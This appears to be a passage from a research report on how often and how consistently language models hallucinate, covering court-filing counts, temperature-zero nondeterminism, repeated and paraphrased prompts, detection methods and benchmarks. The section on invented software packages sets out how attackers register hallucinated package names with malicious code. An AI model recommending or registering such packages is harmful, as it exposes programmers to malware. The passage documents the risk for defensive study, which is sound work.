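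These cases show that hallucinations get past professionals who have strong reasons to check their work. We can't use them to estimate how often models hallucinate, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers and consultants have written with AI. Trackers also miss any citation the model invented if the lawyer removed it or if no judge or opponent noticed it. The table uses made-up numbers to show how different error rates can lead to the same count.

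| Filings written with AI | Drafts with an invented citation | Of those, missed by the lawyer | Of those, noticed after filing | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | 10% | 80% | 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 1,600 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.2% | 10% | 80% | 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 10% | 8% | 1,600 |

All four rows give totals close to the actual count of 1,598, although the share of drafts with an invented citation ranges from 0.2% to 20%. The second and fourth rows have the same number of filings, but the fourth gives a similar total with ten times the error rate because courts notice only a tenth as large a share of the errors.

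An increase in the count is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that more lawyers are using AI, that fewer of them check its output, or that judges have learned to look for invented citations. The count can rise even while newer models invent fewer references. Many reports also don't identify the model version, and a case may reach a tracker months after the model wrote the text, so one month's count can include errors from models of very different ages.

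So many people use chatbots that even a very low error rate would produce such cases regularly. According to Particle News, ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users in 2025. If each of them received ten factual replies a week and only 0.1% of those contained a serious error, that would be 8 million seriously wrong replies a week. A few thousand public embarrassments could therefore occur whether the error rate is far below 1% or far above it.

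### Errors that nobody notices

Users' own impressions, like case reports, depend on who chooses to speak up and which errors people notice. Futurism's *Lie With A Smile* describes a Reddit user who found that GPT-5 got basic facts wrong more than half the time, and who might have missed other hallucinations without checking. That is several times OpenAI's rate for either GPT-5 model. The user may have asked unusually difficult questions. People who get good answers also rarely write posts about them, so such reports are likely to overrepresent frustrated users.

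Unnoticed errors bias impressions the other way. In OpenAI's check of its grader, people assigned to judge individual claims still missed errors that the grader found. Someone reading a whole reply for another purpose will probably miss more. Users are also more likely to flag some kinds of error than others. A programmer who calls a nonexistent function soon finds out because the program fails to run, but someone who reads the wrong date for a treaty may never have a reason to check it.

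A good personal record with a chatbot is weaker evidence than it seems, because users may miss errors. If a user has read 100 replies and noticed no errors, the upper 95% confidence bound on the true error rate is about 3% assuming they would notice every error, but about 15% assuming they would notice only one in five. A user who notices one in five would have to read about 1,500 replies without noticing an error to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 1%.

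## Asking the same model the same question again

To find out which errors recur, researchers have to run the same prompts several times and compare the false answers. The replies may differ even at a temperature of zero.

### Why replies differ at a temperature of zero

The clearest explanation is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

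A model calculates its token probabilities with a huge number of additions. To save time, a company's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. The same batch always gives the same results. But a user can't control how many other people are sending requests, so the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities a minute later.

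These rounding differences are usually too small to change the reply. They matter only when they reverse the order of two almost equally probable tokens. The model then continues from a different text, so one changed token can alter everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of processors has the same effect. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different final answer.

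Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab changed the software to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

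Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Replies can therefore differ in wording but make the same claim, so a study of recurrence has to compare the claims in the replies. Fixing the arithmetic, like lowering the temperature, makes replies more repeatable but not more accurate.

The fix makes the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies, and the best repeatable version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another widely used program for running models adopted the method. People who run their own models can remove this source of variation, but users of a commercial chatbot depend on the company to do it.

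### How far the answers themselves move

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this variation affects test results. The researchers gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by up to 15% between its best and worst runs. When they ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own processors without the usual methods for speeding up a server, its output was the same every time, which fits the later explanation from Thinking Machines Lab.

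When GPT-4o answered a set of logic puzzles ten times, it picked the same option every time for 99.6% of the questions, but all ten replies were worded identically for only 37%.

Their results also allow a rough estimate of how often a model repeated the same wrong answer in all ten runs. For each set, they report the share of questions the model answered correctly every time and the share it answered the same way every time. Subtracting the first from the second gives the share with the same wrong answer every time. The table compares this with the share of wrong answers in a typical run, for two older OpenAI models whose prompts included a few solved examples.

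| Subject | GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrong in a typical run | Same wrong answer in all ten | GPT-4o, wrong in a typical run | Same wrong answer in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public relations | 31% | 22% | 24% | 19% |
| European history | 19% | 16% | 19% | 9% |
| Professional accounting | 49% | 42% | 26% | 9% |
| College mathematics | 62% | 55% | 31% | 6% |

In college mathematics, about nine in ten of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors recurred in every run, compared with about one in five of GPT-4o's. Reply length may explain much of the difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ten replies were word-for-word identical for 76% of the questions, which suggests that it mostly just stated an option. GPT-4o's ten replies were never all identical, so it probably wrote out its working and had more chances to diverge. Atil and colleagues found that longer output was associated with less stable answers across all the models.

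This seems to conflict with Althoubi's finding that wrong answers match more often when a model reasons first. Althoubi's comparison is the better evidence on reasoning, because Atil and colleagues compared different models and tasks. Multiple-choice tests are also limited here because, with four options, two wrong guesses will often match by chance. Many of the mathematics errors are probably calculation mistakes rather than invented facts.

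### How often a false answer repeats

Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, studied recurrence with open-ended questions, where a model has to produce the answer itself. They took questions from three public collections of trivia and general knowledge and asked four small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each question three times with different random seeds. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, write one token at a time. The other two, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, are diffusion models, which start with a masked reply and fill it in over many steps.

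Darshan and colleagues counted a prompt as hallucinated if none of the three replies contained the right answer, and as stable if at least two of the three gave the same wrong answer. LLaDA answered baseball all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but he plays football. His Japanese name may have led to that answer, since baseball is very popular in Japan. When asked who composed *The Mission*, the same model answered "various", then James Horner, then The Doors, but the composer was Ennio Morricone.

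Most hallucinated prompts were stable for three of the models, but not for Dream. The share of stable prompts depends heavily on how answers are matched. The main analysis compares their wording. In a stricter check, a second program counts two answers as the same only if each implies the other. The ranges below cover the three collections of questions.

| Model | Stable, comparing words | Stable, comparing meaning |
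|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77% | 20–44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77% | 23–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% | 37–56% |
| Dream 7B | 16–30% | 7–20% |

The true shares may lie between the two columns. The stricter check can separate answers that most readers would call the same, such as a full date and the year alone. The looser one can group replies that aren't hallucinations. For example, the paper counts as a stable error a reply Llama gave three times, that there are several cathedrals of that name and it can't determine the religion of the one in question, which is closer to an abstention. Such replies were rare for LLaDA and Dream, but the paper has no comparable count for Llama or Qwen.

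The way the prompts were chosen also makes errors look more stable than they are, because it excludes most errors that come and go. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to 100 questions and gets another 100 wrong half the time. One pass would contain about 150 errors, a third of them from the second group. But a question counts as hallucinated only if the model gets it wrong three times in a row, which has a one-in-eight chance of happening for each question in the second group. About 12 of those questions would therefore count, making up only a tenth of the hallucinated questions.

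Three runs is also a small sample. A false answer that appears half the time has a 50% chance of appearing in at least two of three runs, which would make it look stable. When Darshan and colleagues asked LLaDA each question in a smaller set 18 times, the new labels agreed with those from three runs on about 79% of hallucinated prompts.

Whether an error is stable depends on the model as well as the question, so a list of questions that tend to cause errors won't predict which errors a given model repeats. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 of the 600 prompts they shared. Their errors were stable in both models on 67 of these prompts, stable only in LLaDA on 181, stable only in Dream on 17, and variable in both on 82. Asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel (*The Mystery of Edwin Drood*), LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles.

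Stable errors seem to make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. It counted an error as stable only if all 16 answers to a question, one at a temperature of zero and 15 at 0.5, were false and had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer variable errors than smaller ones, but about as many stable errors or slightly more.

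This agrees with the pattern in the SimpleQA case study by Kalai and colleagues, where the model that abstained most also had the largest share of errors that persisted on a second attempt. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern across a range of model sizes within each family, which is stronger evidence than one unusual model. But their largest models date from 2024, and they left refusals out of the analysis. A frontier model that has learned to abstain when unsure could have fewer errors of both kinds.

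### Invented software packages

Recurrence is easier to measure with software packages, because an invented name either matches an earlier one exactly or it doesn't. A package is ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked every package the models recommended against the registries. About 5% of the package names from commercial models didn't exist, compared with about 22% of those from open models.

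They then took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times, using GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B. The original invented name came back more than once in 58% of cases, including 43% where it came back in all ten runs. It never came back in 39%.

| Times the invented name came back in ten runs | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 1 | about 3% |
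| 2 to 9 | about 15% |
| 10 | 43% |

Most names recurred either almost every time or almost never, so an average describes few of them well. Across all the names, a single rerun would have produced the same name between 46% and 57% of the time. This is roughly the chance of reproducing a hallucination after seeing it once, because the prompts came from errors in an ordinary first pass. Unlike Darshan and colleagues, Spracklen and colleagues didn't require a prompt to fail repeatedly before including it.

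Ten runs can't show that a name will never return. A name with a 10% chance of appearing in each run would be absent from all ten about 35% of the time. Similarly, a name that appeared in all ten could be missing from the eleventh.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove these errors. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight open models, some of them very small. With ordinary sampling, 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented, and the rate varied slightly between repeats. When the software always took the most probable token, the rate was 19.3% and did not vary. Most of the invented names were apparently the models' most likely answers rather than results of random sampling.

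In the study by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models, even though several of the models belonged to the same families.

Invented package names that recur create a security risk. An attacker can ask a model coding questions, collect the names it invents, and upload malicious code to the registry under one of them. If the model later recommends that name to a programmer who installs the package without checking it, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. Looking the name up in the registry offers no protection, because by then the package exists. A name that appeared only once would be little use to an attacker.

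In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an early demonstration by the security researcher Bar Lanyado. Models repeatedly told users to install "huggingface-cli", which was not the correct name of the package. Lanyado uploaded a harmless package under that name and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of these may have come from automated systems that copy or scan new packages, so the figure doesn't measure how many people the models misled.

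In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the prompts from the earlier study to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Of 2,282 distinct invented names, 25 appeared in the registries within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Researchers and defenders also register such names, so most of the 25 may be harmless. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware.

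Part of Churilov's list became public by accident, so the study could check whether publication attracts attackers. About 1% of the public names were registered, and so were about 1% of the others. But the groups were so small that the study would have missed any rise to less than about 10%.

Churilov's rates are close to the 3.6% that Spracklen and colleagues measured for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in their study, so invented packages have not become much rarer. But each of the newer models answered each prompt only once, so we can't tell from these results whether 43% of the invented names would still come back every time a prompt was repeated.

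### Detecting hallucinations by disagreement

Someone who doesn't know the right answer can still notice errors that vary between replies by asking the question again. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) automated this check. It has a model write several replies to the same prompt and flags statements that the other replies don't support. The method needs no outside source of facts and no access to the model's internal calculations. The paper tested it on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people.

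Farquhar and colleagues refined the idea with a measure called semantic entropy. They sample about ten answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If a model answers 1932 seven times, 1933 twice and 1934 once, the semantic entropy is about 0.80. Ten different years give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. If all ten answers are 1932, the entropy is zero, even if the model words some of them as "It opened in 1932". It is also zero if all ten answers are 1933, so the method can't catch an error the model repeats every time.

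To compare such methods, researchers use the probability that a detector will rate a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and tasks, against 0.69 for a version that compares exact wording. They say that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. It still beat methods that can catch other kinds of mistakes, so they inferred that errors that vary between attempts were a main source of wrong answers in the models they tested, most of which date from 2023.

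Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were stable. The low scores follow almost directly from their definition, which counts an error as stable only if every sampled answer has the same meaning. Darshan and colleagues point out the same circularity in their own comparison. When they used measures of disagreement less closely tied to their definition, stable errors were still harder to detect, but the gap was smaller.

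Methods that don't rely on disagreement provide a better test. Tan and colleagues trained a small program, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal calculations whether its answer was wrong. On questions from a collection not used in training, the probe scored 0.86 to 0.92 for variable errors and 0.69 to 0.79 for stable ones. So stable errors also look more like correct answers inside the model than variable errors do, but the probe can still partly distinguish them. Adding the internal calculations of a second model that read the first model's answer raised the scores for stable errors to between 0.79 and 0.88.

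Filtering by disagreement also changes which errors users see. Suppose a model always answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, gives the same wrong answer every time to 50, and gives a different wrong answer each time to the other 50. If it withholds every answer that a second attempt contradicts, the share of its answers that are wrong falls from 10% to about 5%, and anyone can reproduce the errors that remain. A user who asks twice and gets different answers has strong evidence that at least one is wrong, but getting the same answer twice is much weaker evidence that it is right.

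### What repeated runs show about frontier models

Little published evidence shows how often 2026 frontier models repeat their false answers. The closest evidence is the SimpleQA case study, but it tested models from 2025 and gave them only two attempts at each question, which is too few to distinguish errors that appear in every run from those that appear in most.

Several 2026 studies ran recent models repeatedly but didn't directly measure whether the same hallucinations recurred. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gave each model the same test on Scrum, a project management method, five times. Gemini 3 Flash's best and worst scores differed by as little as 0.2 points, so it probably missed mostly the same questions each time, though similar totals don't prove this. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had three models pick out genes that met a statistical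 threshold. Their selections were nearly identical from run to run, yet some had no genes in common with the correct list. Both tasks leave much less room for variation than an open question about an obscure person.

Open questions to chatbots with web access produce far more varied replies. *Ask Again* (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 50 times each and compared the lists they gave. No set of 50 had more than 19 identical answers. Replies collected further apart in time were no less alike, so the variation arose from one minute to the next rather than from gradual changes to the products. The comparison covers which items appeared and in what order, but not whether they were correct, so the variation doesn't necessarily mean that any answers were false.

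Fingerbank, a company that identifies devices on computer networks, sent ten identification prompts to seven models, ten times each, for *Measuring LLM Consistency* (2026). It reported "hallucination" rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 18% for Grok 4.3, but the rate is the share of answers that differed from the model's most common one. A model that repeated the same wrong answer to each prompt would score 0%, better than the 10% for a model that was right nine times out of ten. The figures do show that recent models differ in consistency, at least on these ten prompts.

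A proper study would also need a grader that reaches the same verdict each time it checks the same answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) ran automatic checkers three times on the same answers about heart disease. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the hallucinations that a later audit confirmed, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. About 12% of those caught were flagged in all three runs. With a grader this inconsistent, a false statement that appears in every reply could look intermittent.

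## Whether an error survives a change of wording

A hallucination that recurs every time a prompt is repeated may still depend on the prompt's exact wording. In the bridge example, suppose a model always answers 1933 to "When did the bridge open?" If it gives the correct year, 1932, when the user asks for "the year of the bridge's opening", the error is specific to one prompt. If it answers 1933 however the user asks, the error is like a false belief. Nearly everyone who asks for the year will then get the wrong one, and a user who rephrases the question to check the answer will get 1933 again.

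Rewording a question is a harder test than repeating it because it changes the text from which the model calculates its probabilities, while repetition changes only the random draw and some small rounding differences. Rewording is also harder to do fairly, because the new question may mean something slightly different. For example, a bridge can carry traffic before its official opening, so a model may be right to give one year for when the bridge first carried traffic and another for when it officially opened.

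### Same accuracy, different answers

A model's average score can stay steady across different wordings of a prompt while its answers to individual questions change. For example, a model might answer 35 of 100 questions correctly with each of two versions of a prompt, but not the same 35. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) calls this prompt multiplicity and measures it by ambiguity, the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different choices.

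The researchers tested 16 open models, all from 2024 or earlier, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They took the option each model assigned the highest probability as its answer, rather than having it write a reply, so no random draw affected the result. The table shows three of the sets: TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions; Wiki-FACTOR, where the task is to pick the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage; and Med-HALT, which covers medicine.

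| Test | What changed between versions | Versions of each question | Questions with a changed choice, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Order of six solved examples | 50 | 14–23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wording, by automatic paraphrase | 10 | 37–48% |
| Med-HALT | Order of the answer options | 20 | 31–70% |

On Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat answered about 35% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points between versions. Yet the model changed its choice on about 61% of the questions, and ten of the 16 models changed theirs on more than half. Average accuracy can stay steady despite these changes because answers that go from right to wrong are offset by others that go from wrong to right, and switching between wrong options doesn't affect accuracy.

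Ambiguity is a strict measure because a question counts as ambiguous if the model's choice differs in even one of 20 versions. If each reshuffle had a 3% chance of changing the choice, about 46% of questions would count as ambiguous. Many of the Med-HALT models also scored only about 28%, not far above the 20% to 25% expected from guessing, and some questions refer to images that the models never received. The models were therefore guessing on most questions, and guesses can be expected to change between versions.

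A model that tends to pick the option labelled A will change its choice whenever the options move, so reordering them doesn't test the effect of rewording either. Of the three tests, only Wiki-FACTOR used paraphrases, and ten were enough to change the choice on at least 37% of questions. But Ganesh and colleagues didn't check whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning, so some of those changes may have been reasonable.

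### Consistent errors and random ones

To separate lasting errors from shifting ones, Ganesh and colleagues calculate how likely a model is to choose the same answer on two randomly selected versions of a prompt. They call the answer to a question consistent if this chance is at least 80%, which with 20 versions means the model chooses the same answer on at least 18. They then classify each question as consistently right, consistently wrong, or random. The random group includes questions that the model gets right on the standard version but not reliably on the others.

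Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, while far more of the errors on Med-HALT were random. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin did so nine months earlier. The same model chose one, two, three or four as the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth, depending on the order of the options. This fits the theory's prediction that models repeat falsehoods common in their training data but guess inconsistently about facts they lack.

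Some consistent errors may be faults in the answer key. TruthfulQA marks Enrico Fermi as a wrong answer when the question is about people from America who won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Fermi was born in Italy but became a US citizen, so a careful person could give the same answer. When the key is disputable, a model that gives the same reasonable answer every time is repeatedly marked wrong and can appear to have a lasting false belief.

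Ganesh and colleagues also tested four methods of detecting hallucinations, such as measuring the probability of the answer or asking the model whether the answer is correct. They compared each method's average scores for right and wrong answers, then for consistent and random ones. Across the three tests, the scores differed significantly between consistent and random answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six. They conclude that these methods detect consistency rather than correctness.

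That conclusion is too strong for Wiki-FACTOR and Med-HALT, where most of the detectors separated right answers from wrong ones. It holds better for TruthfulQA, where none did at the 5% significance level. This would be expected where most errors are consistent, because measures of uncertainty also tend to miss errors that recur under an unchanged prompt.

Giving the models documents to consult made more answers consistently right and turned many consistent errors into random ones. The search program ranked documents by the words they shared with the prompt, so a paraphrase could bring up a different document. In one case, a model nearly always chose a sentence saying that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992. With search, some paraphrases brought up a document giving the correct year, 1989, and the model switched to that year, which made its answers more accurate but less consistent.

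On Wiki-FACTOR, paraphrasing changed the retrieved documents for about 70% to 75% of the questions with random answers, but for fewer than 30% of the questions with consistently right answers. This is evidence that search caused much of the inconsistency. The evidence is weaker on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, because the documents changed for at least 80% of questions in every group. A search program that matches meaning instead of words might be less sensitive to paraphrase.

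### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Some errors persist across several prompts but disappear when someone asks the question plainly. To find such errors, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, first identified questions that a model could answer. They showed the model three solved examples, asked each question six times, and kept only the questions it answered correctly every time.

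They then put the same questions in two different settings. In one, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the other, which contains spelling mistakes, a student named Bob answers questions from a cleverer student named Alice, and Bob only needs to pass a test. If the model now gave a wrong answer, it couldn't be because it had never learned the right one.

Many of these errors came with low certainty, but 10% to 40% came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. One measure was the probability of the answer's first token. The threshold for high certainty was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Mistral-Instruct, for example, correctly named Scholastic as a publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* when asked plainly. In the child's setting, it named the author, J.K. Rowling, with a probability of 0.99.

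At least two of the six example errors in the paper are defensible answers. Gemma-Instruct's answer for the actor who played the mother in *Lost in Space* was Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake. Gemma's term for the number of different species in an area was "species richness", the standard term. A correct answer missing from the answer key is especially likely to look like a confident error, because the model's confidence may be justified.

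To test whether the confident errors were noise, Simhi and colleagues checked whether they fell on the same questions in both settings. They used the Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If a model makes 100 confident errors in each setting and 40 of them are on the same questions, the two sets cover 160 questions, so the overlap is 40/160, or 25%.

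Two sets can also overlap by chance, so the researchers ran a permutation test. For each setting, they drew a random group from all of a model's errors, regardless of certainty, that was the same size as the confident group. They then calculated how much the two random groups overlapped, and repeated the process 10,000 times. If the random groups almost never overlap as much as the confident ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

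When certainty was measured by first-token probability, confident errors overlapped by 18% to 36% across the models and question sets, compared with 3% to 13% for the random groups. If the two groups of confident errors were the same size, an overlap of 18% would mean that about 31% of the confident errors in one setting were also confident errors in the other. An overlap of 36% would mean about 53% were.

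These results show that a model tends to fail confidently on the same questions, but they don't show that it gives the same false answer. The least certain errors also overlapped more than they would by chance, so certainty explains only part of the pattern. In models tuned to follow instructions, which are closer to chatbots, the overlap was 10% to 19% for the least certain errors and 18% to 36% for the confident ones. The difference between the two was smaller in the untuned models.

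A prompt that includes a school story with deliberate mistakes might produce unusual errors. In the follow-up paper *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) added 56 prompts that were more natural, in seven groups that included ordinary requests for help, and had people rate how neutral the prompts seemed. Across all the settings, models gave wrong answers to about 4% to 14% of the questions they had answered correctly six times out of six.

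When a prompt told Gemma 2 9B to be "fully correct and factual", the model changed its name for a solid with five flat faces from the correct "pentahedron" to "pentagon", a flat shape. With the natural prompts, 9% to 43% of errors were confident. On one of the two question sets, the average overlap between pairs of prompt groups was 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% by chance, again using first-token probability.

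Wording may not explain all of the new errors. The original questions came with three solved examples, while the altered prompts had only one, and a model may make more mistakes with fewer examples. A fairer comparison would change the setting but keep the same examples.

Simhi and colleagues found separate evidence that the models still held the right answers. They adjusted a model's internal calculations in a direction associated with correct answers. On one set of trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions it had never got right. The adjustment added no new information, so it probably helped the model use what it had already learned.

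Kim and colleagues wouldn't class these errors as persistent, because some wordings produce a correct answer. But rewording a question can also introduce an error, and a user who happened to choose a wording that causes one might see it repeatedly. The user couldn't tell from the model's certainty that the answer was wrong.

The risk seems modest for facts that a model knows well. The models kept their correct answers in at least 86% of cases when the prompt changed. Most of the instability on Med-HALT probably comes from questions that the models couldn't answer reliably in the first place.

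### When a model becomes stable but wrong

A model that gives the same answer to every paraphrase of a question isn't necessarily right. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, gave a model several paraphrases of a question at a temperature of zero and recorded the share of replies that matched the most common one. When they removed 32% of the parameters of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and retrained the rest, average agreement rose from 23.8% to 55.9%.

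In one example, the original model was asked for the largest planet in ten different ways. Its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and no answer appeared more than twice. The compressed model answered six times that the largest planet is the sun.

This example isn't typical of their results on factual questions. Across 50 of these, with ten paraphrases each, compression cut average agreement from 44% to 23%. On 50 arithmetic questions, agreement rose only slightly, from 30% to 32%, and Flouro and Chadwick say that the original model had varied in how it formatted its answers. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore reflect formatting rather than content. Their company, SparseTech, is developing the compression method. The example shows that a model can become stable but wrong, but the results don't show that compression usually has this effect, least of all in a frontier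 model.

They also use the word "hallucination" in nearly the reverse of its usual sense. They reserve it for answers that change between paraphrases and call a stable false answer "incorrectness". By that definition, hallucinations can't survive rewording, and the sun reply isn't a hallucination.

### Humanity's First Exam

All the models in these experiments are small. *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of easy questions that Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, covers frontier models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave its 544 prompts, some with images, to 18 models. One prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

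The prompts come in 136 families. Each family has an original prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models answered each prompt six times without web search or the ability to run code.

Two measures turn repeated attempts into scores. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and passᵏ is the chance that all k are right. If a model has a probability p of answering a prompt correctly, and its attempts are independent:

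pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

passᵏ = pᵏ

A model that is right 90% of the time has a pass@4 of 99.99% but a pass⁴ of about 66%. Pass@4 is useful if someone can check the answers and pick a correct one, but pass⁴ matters more if every answer goes straight to a customer.

Kelly and colleagues extend both measures to families of four prompts. According to Faisal, a model gets credit under family pass⁴ only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. Family pass@4 measures whether the model can solve the family at least once. The five best models scored 100% on family pass@4 and were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their family pass⁴ scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

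GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score and was right on 97.8% of single attempts. It missed 7.6% of families, each tested with 16 answers. Rojas mistakenly describes this as roughly one in thirteen easy questions, when it is one in thirteen families.

Astra's two scores show that its errors fall mostly on a small number of families. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would have answered all 16 correctly in only about 70% of families. It actually did so in 92.4%. If all the errors fell in the other 7.6%, Astra was wrong on about 29% of its attempts at those families.

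A rate near 29% could arise in different ways. Astra might fail every time on one of the four prompts and never on the others, which would give 25%. That error would be easy to reproduce, but a small change to the prompt would remove it. Or Astra might fail on each prompt about three times in ten. That error would survive changes to the prompt but appear in only some runs. A family gets no credit in either case. But the top five models scored 100% on family pass@4, so none of them failed every attempt at any family.

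The exam's variations can change the objects or the layout as well as the wording. The right answer may then change too, so a model can't always repeat the same false statement. The exam therefore tests whether a model repeats a kind of mistake rather than a particular hallucination.

Many of the mistakes are also unlike what people usually call hallucinations. Across all the models, about 73% of wrong answers were failures of visual perception. Faisal reports that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudged positions, directions or paths, and 23% from miscounted objects. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture makes a false statement, but because the error comes from misreading the picture, it is poor evidence about invented dates or court cases. Thirteen of the families test whether a model follows restrictions such as formatting rules, which a reply can break without saying anything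 false.

A model can know many specialist facts and still be unreliable at simple tasks with pictures. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on AA-Omniscience but got only 73.7% of the families entirely right. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbols.

The exam also overstates how often models fail on easy tasks in general, because its makers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong in four attempts. People find these questions easy but not trivial. Human raters answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly on a single attempt, though the makers kept only prompts that at least three of four raters got right.

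If the 73% share of visual errors applied to Astra, about 0.6% of its answers would be wrong for other reasons. Some of those errors would be failures to follow instructions or faulty logic, so less than 0.6% of answers would contain an invented fact. But the exam requires few facts that models tend to invent, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model repeats a false date or citation when the question is reworded.

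## Whether different models and versions make the same errors

A study can show that models fail on the same prompts without showing that they give the same false answer. For example, two models might both be wrong about the year a bridge opened. If one answers 1933 and the other 1934, a user who asks both will see that at least one is wrong, but if both answer 1933, the second answer will seem to confirm the first.

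### Failing on the same prompts

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. If their failures were unrelated, all 67 would almost never fail on the same problem, even if each model were wrong half the time.

Some of the 17 may not be real errors. A wrong answer key, or a marking program that rejects a correct answer in an unusual format, would make every model appear to fail the same problem. Chen had already re-marked all the replies because an earlier program misread wordy ones, and the re-marking changed one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. The problems also test calculation more than recall of facts. There is less evidence on factual questions, though the two small diffusion models that Darshan and colleagues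 tested failed on many of the same trivia prompts.

Multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share, because some of the 67 models will guess correctly. Chen had models answer graduate-level science questions in their own words, and for 12.7% of the questions, no model answered correctly.

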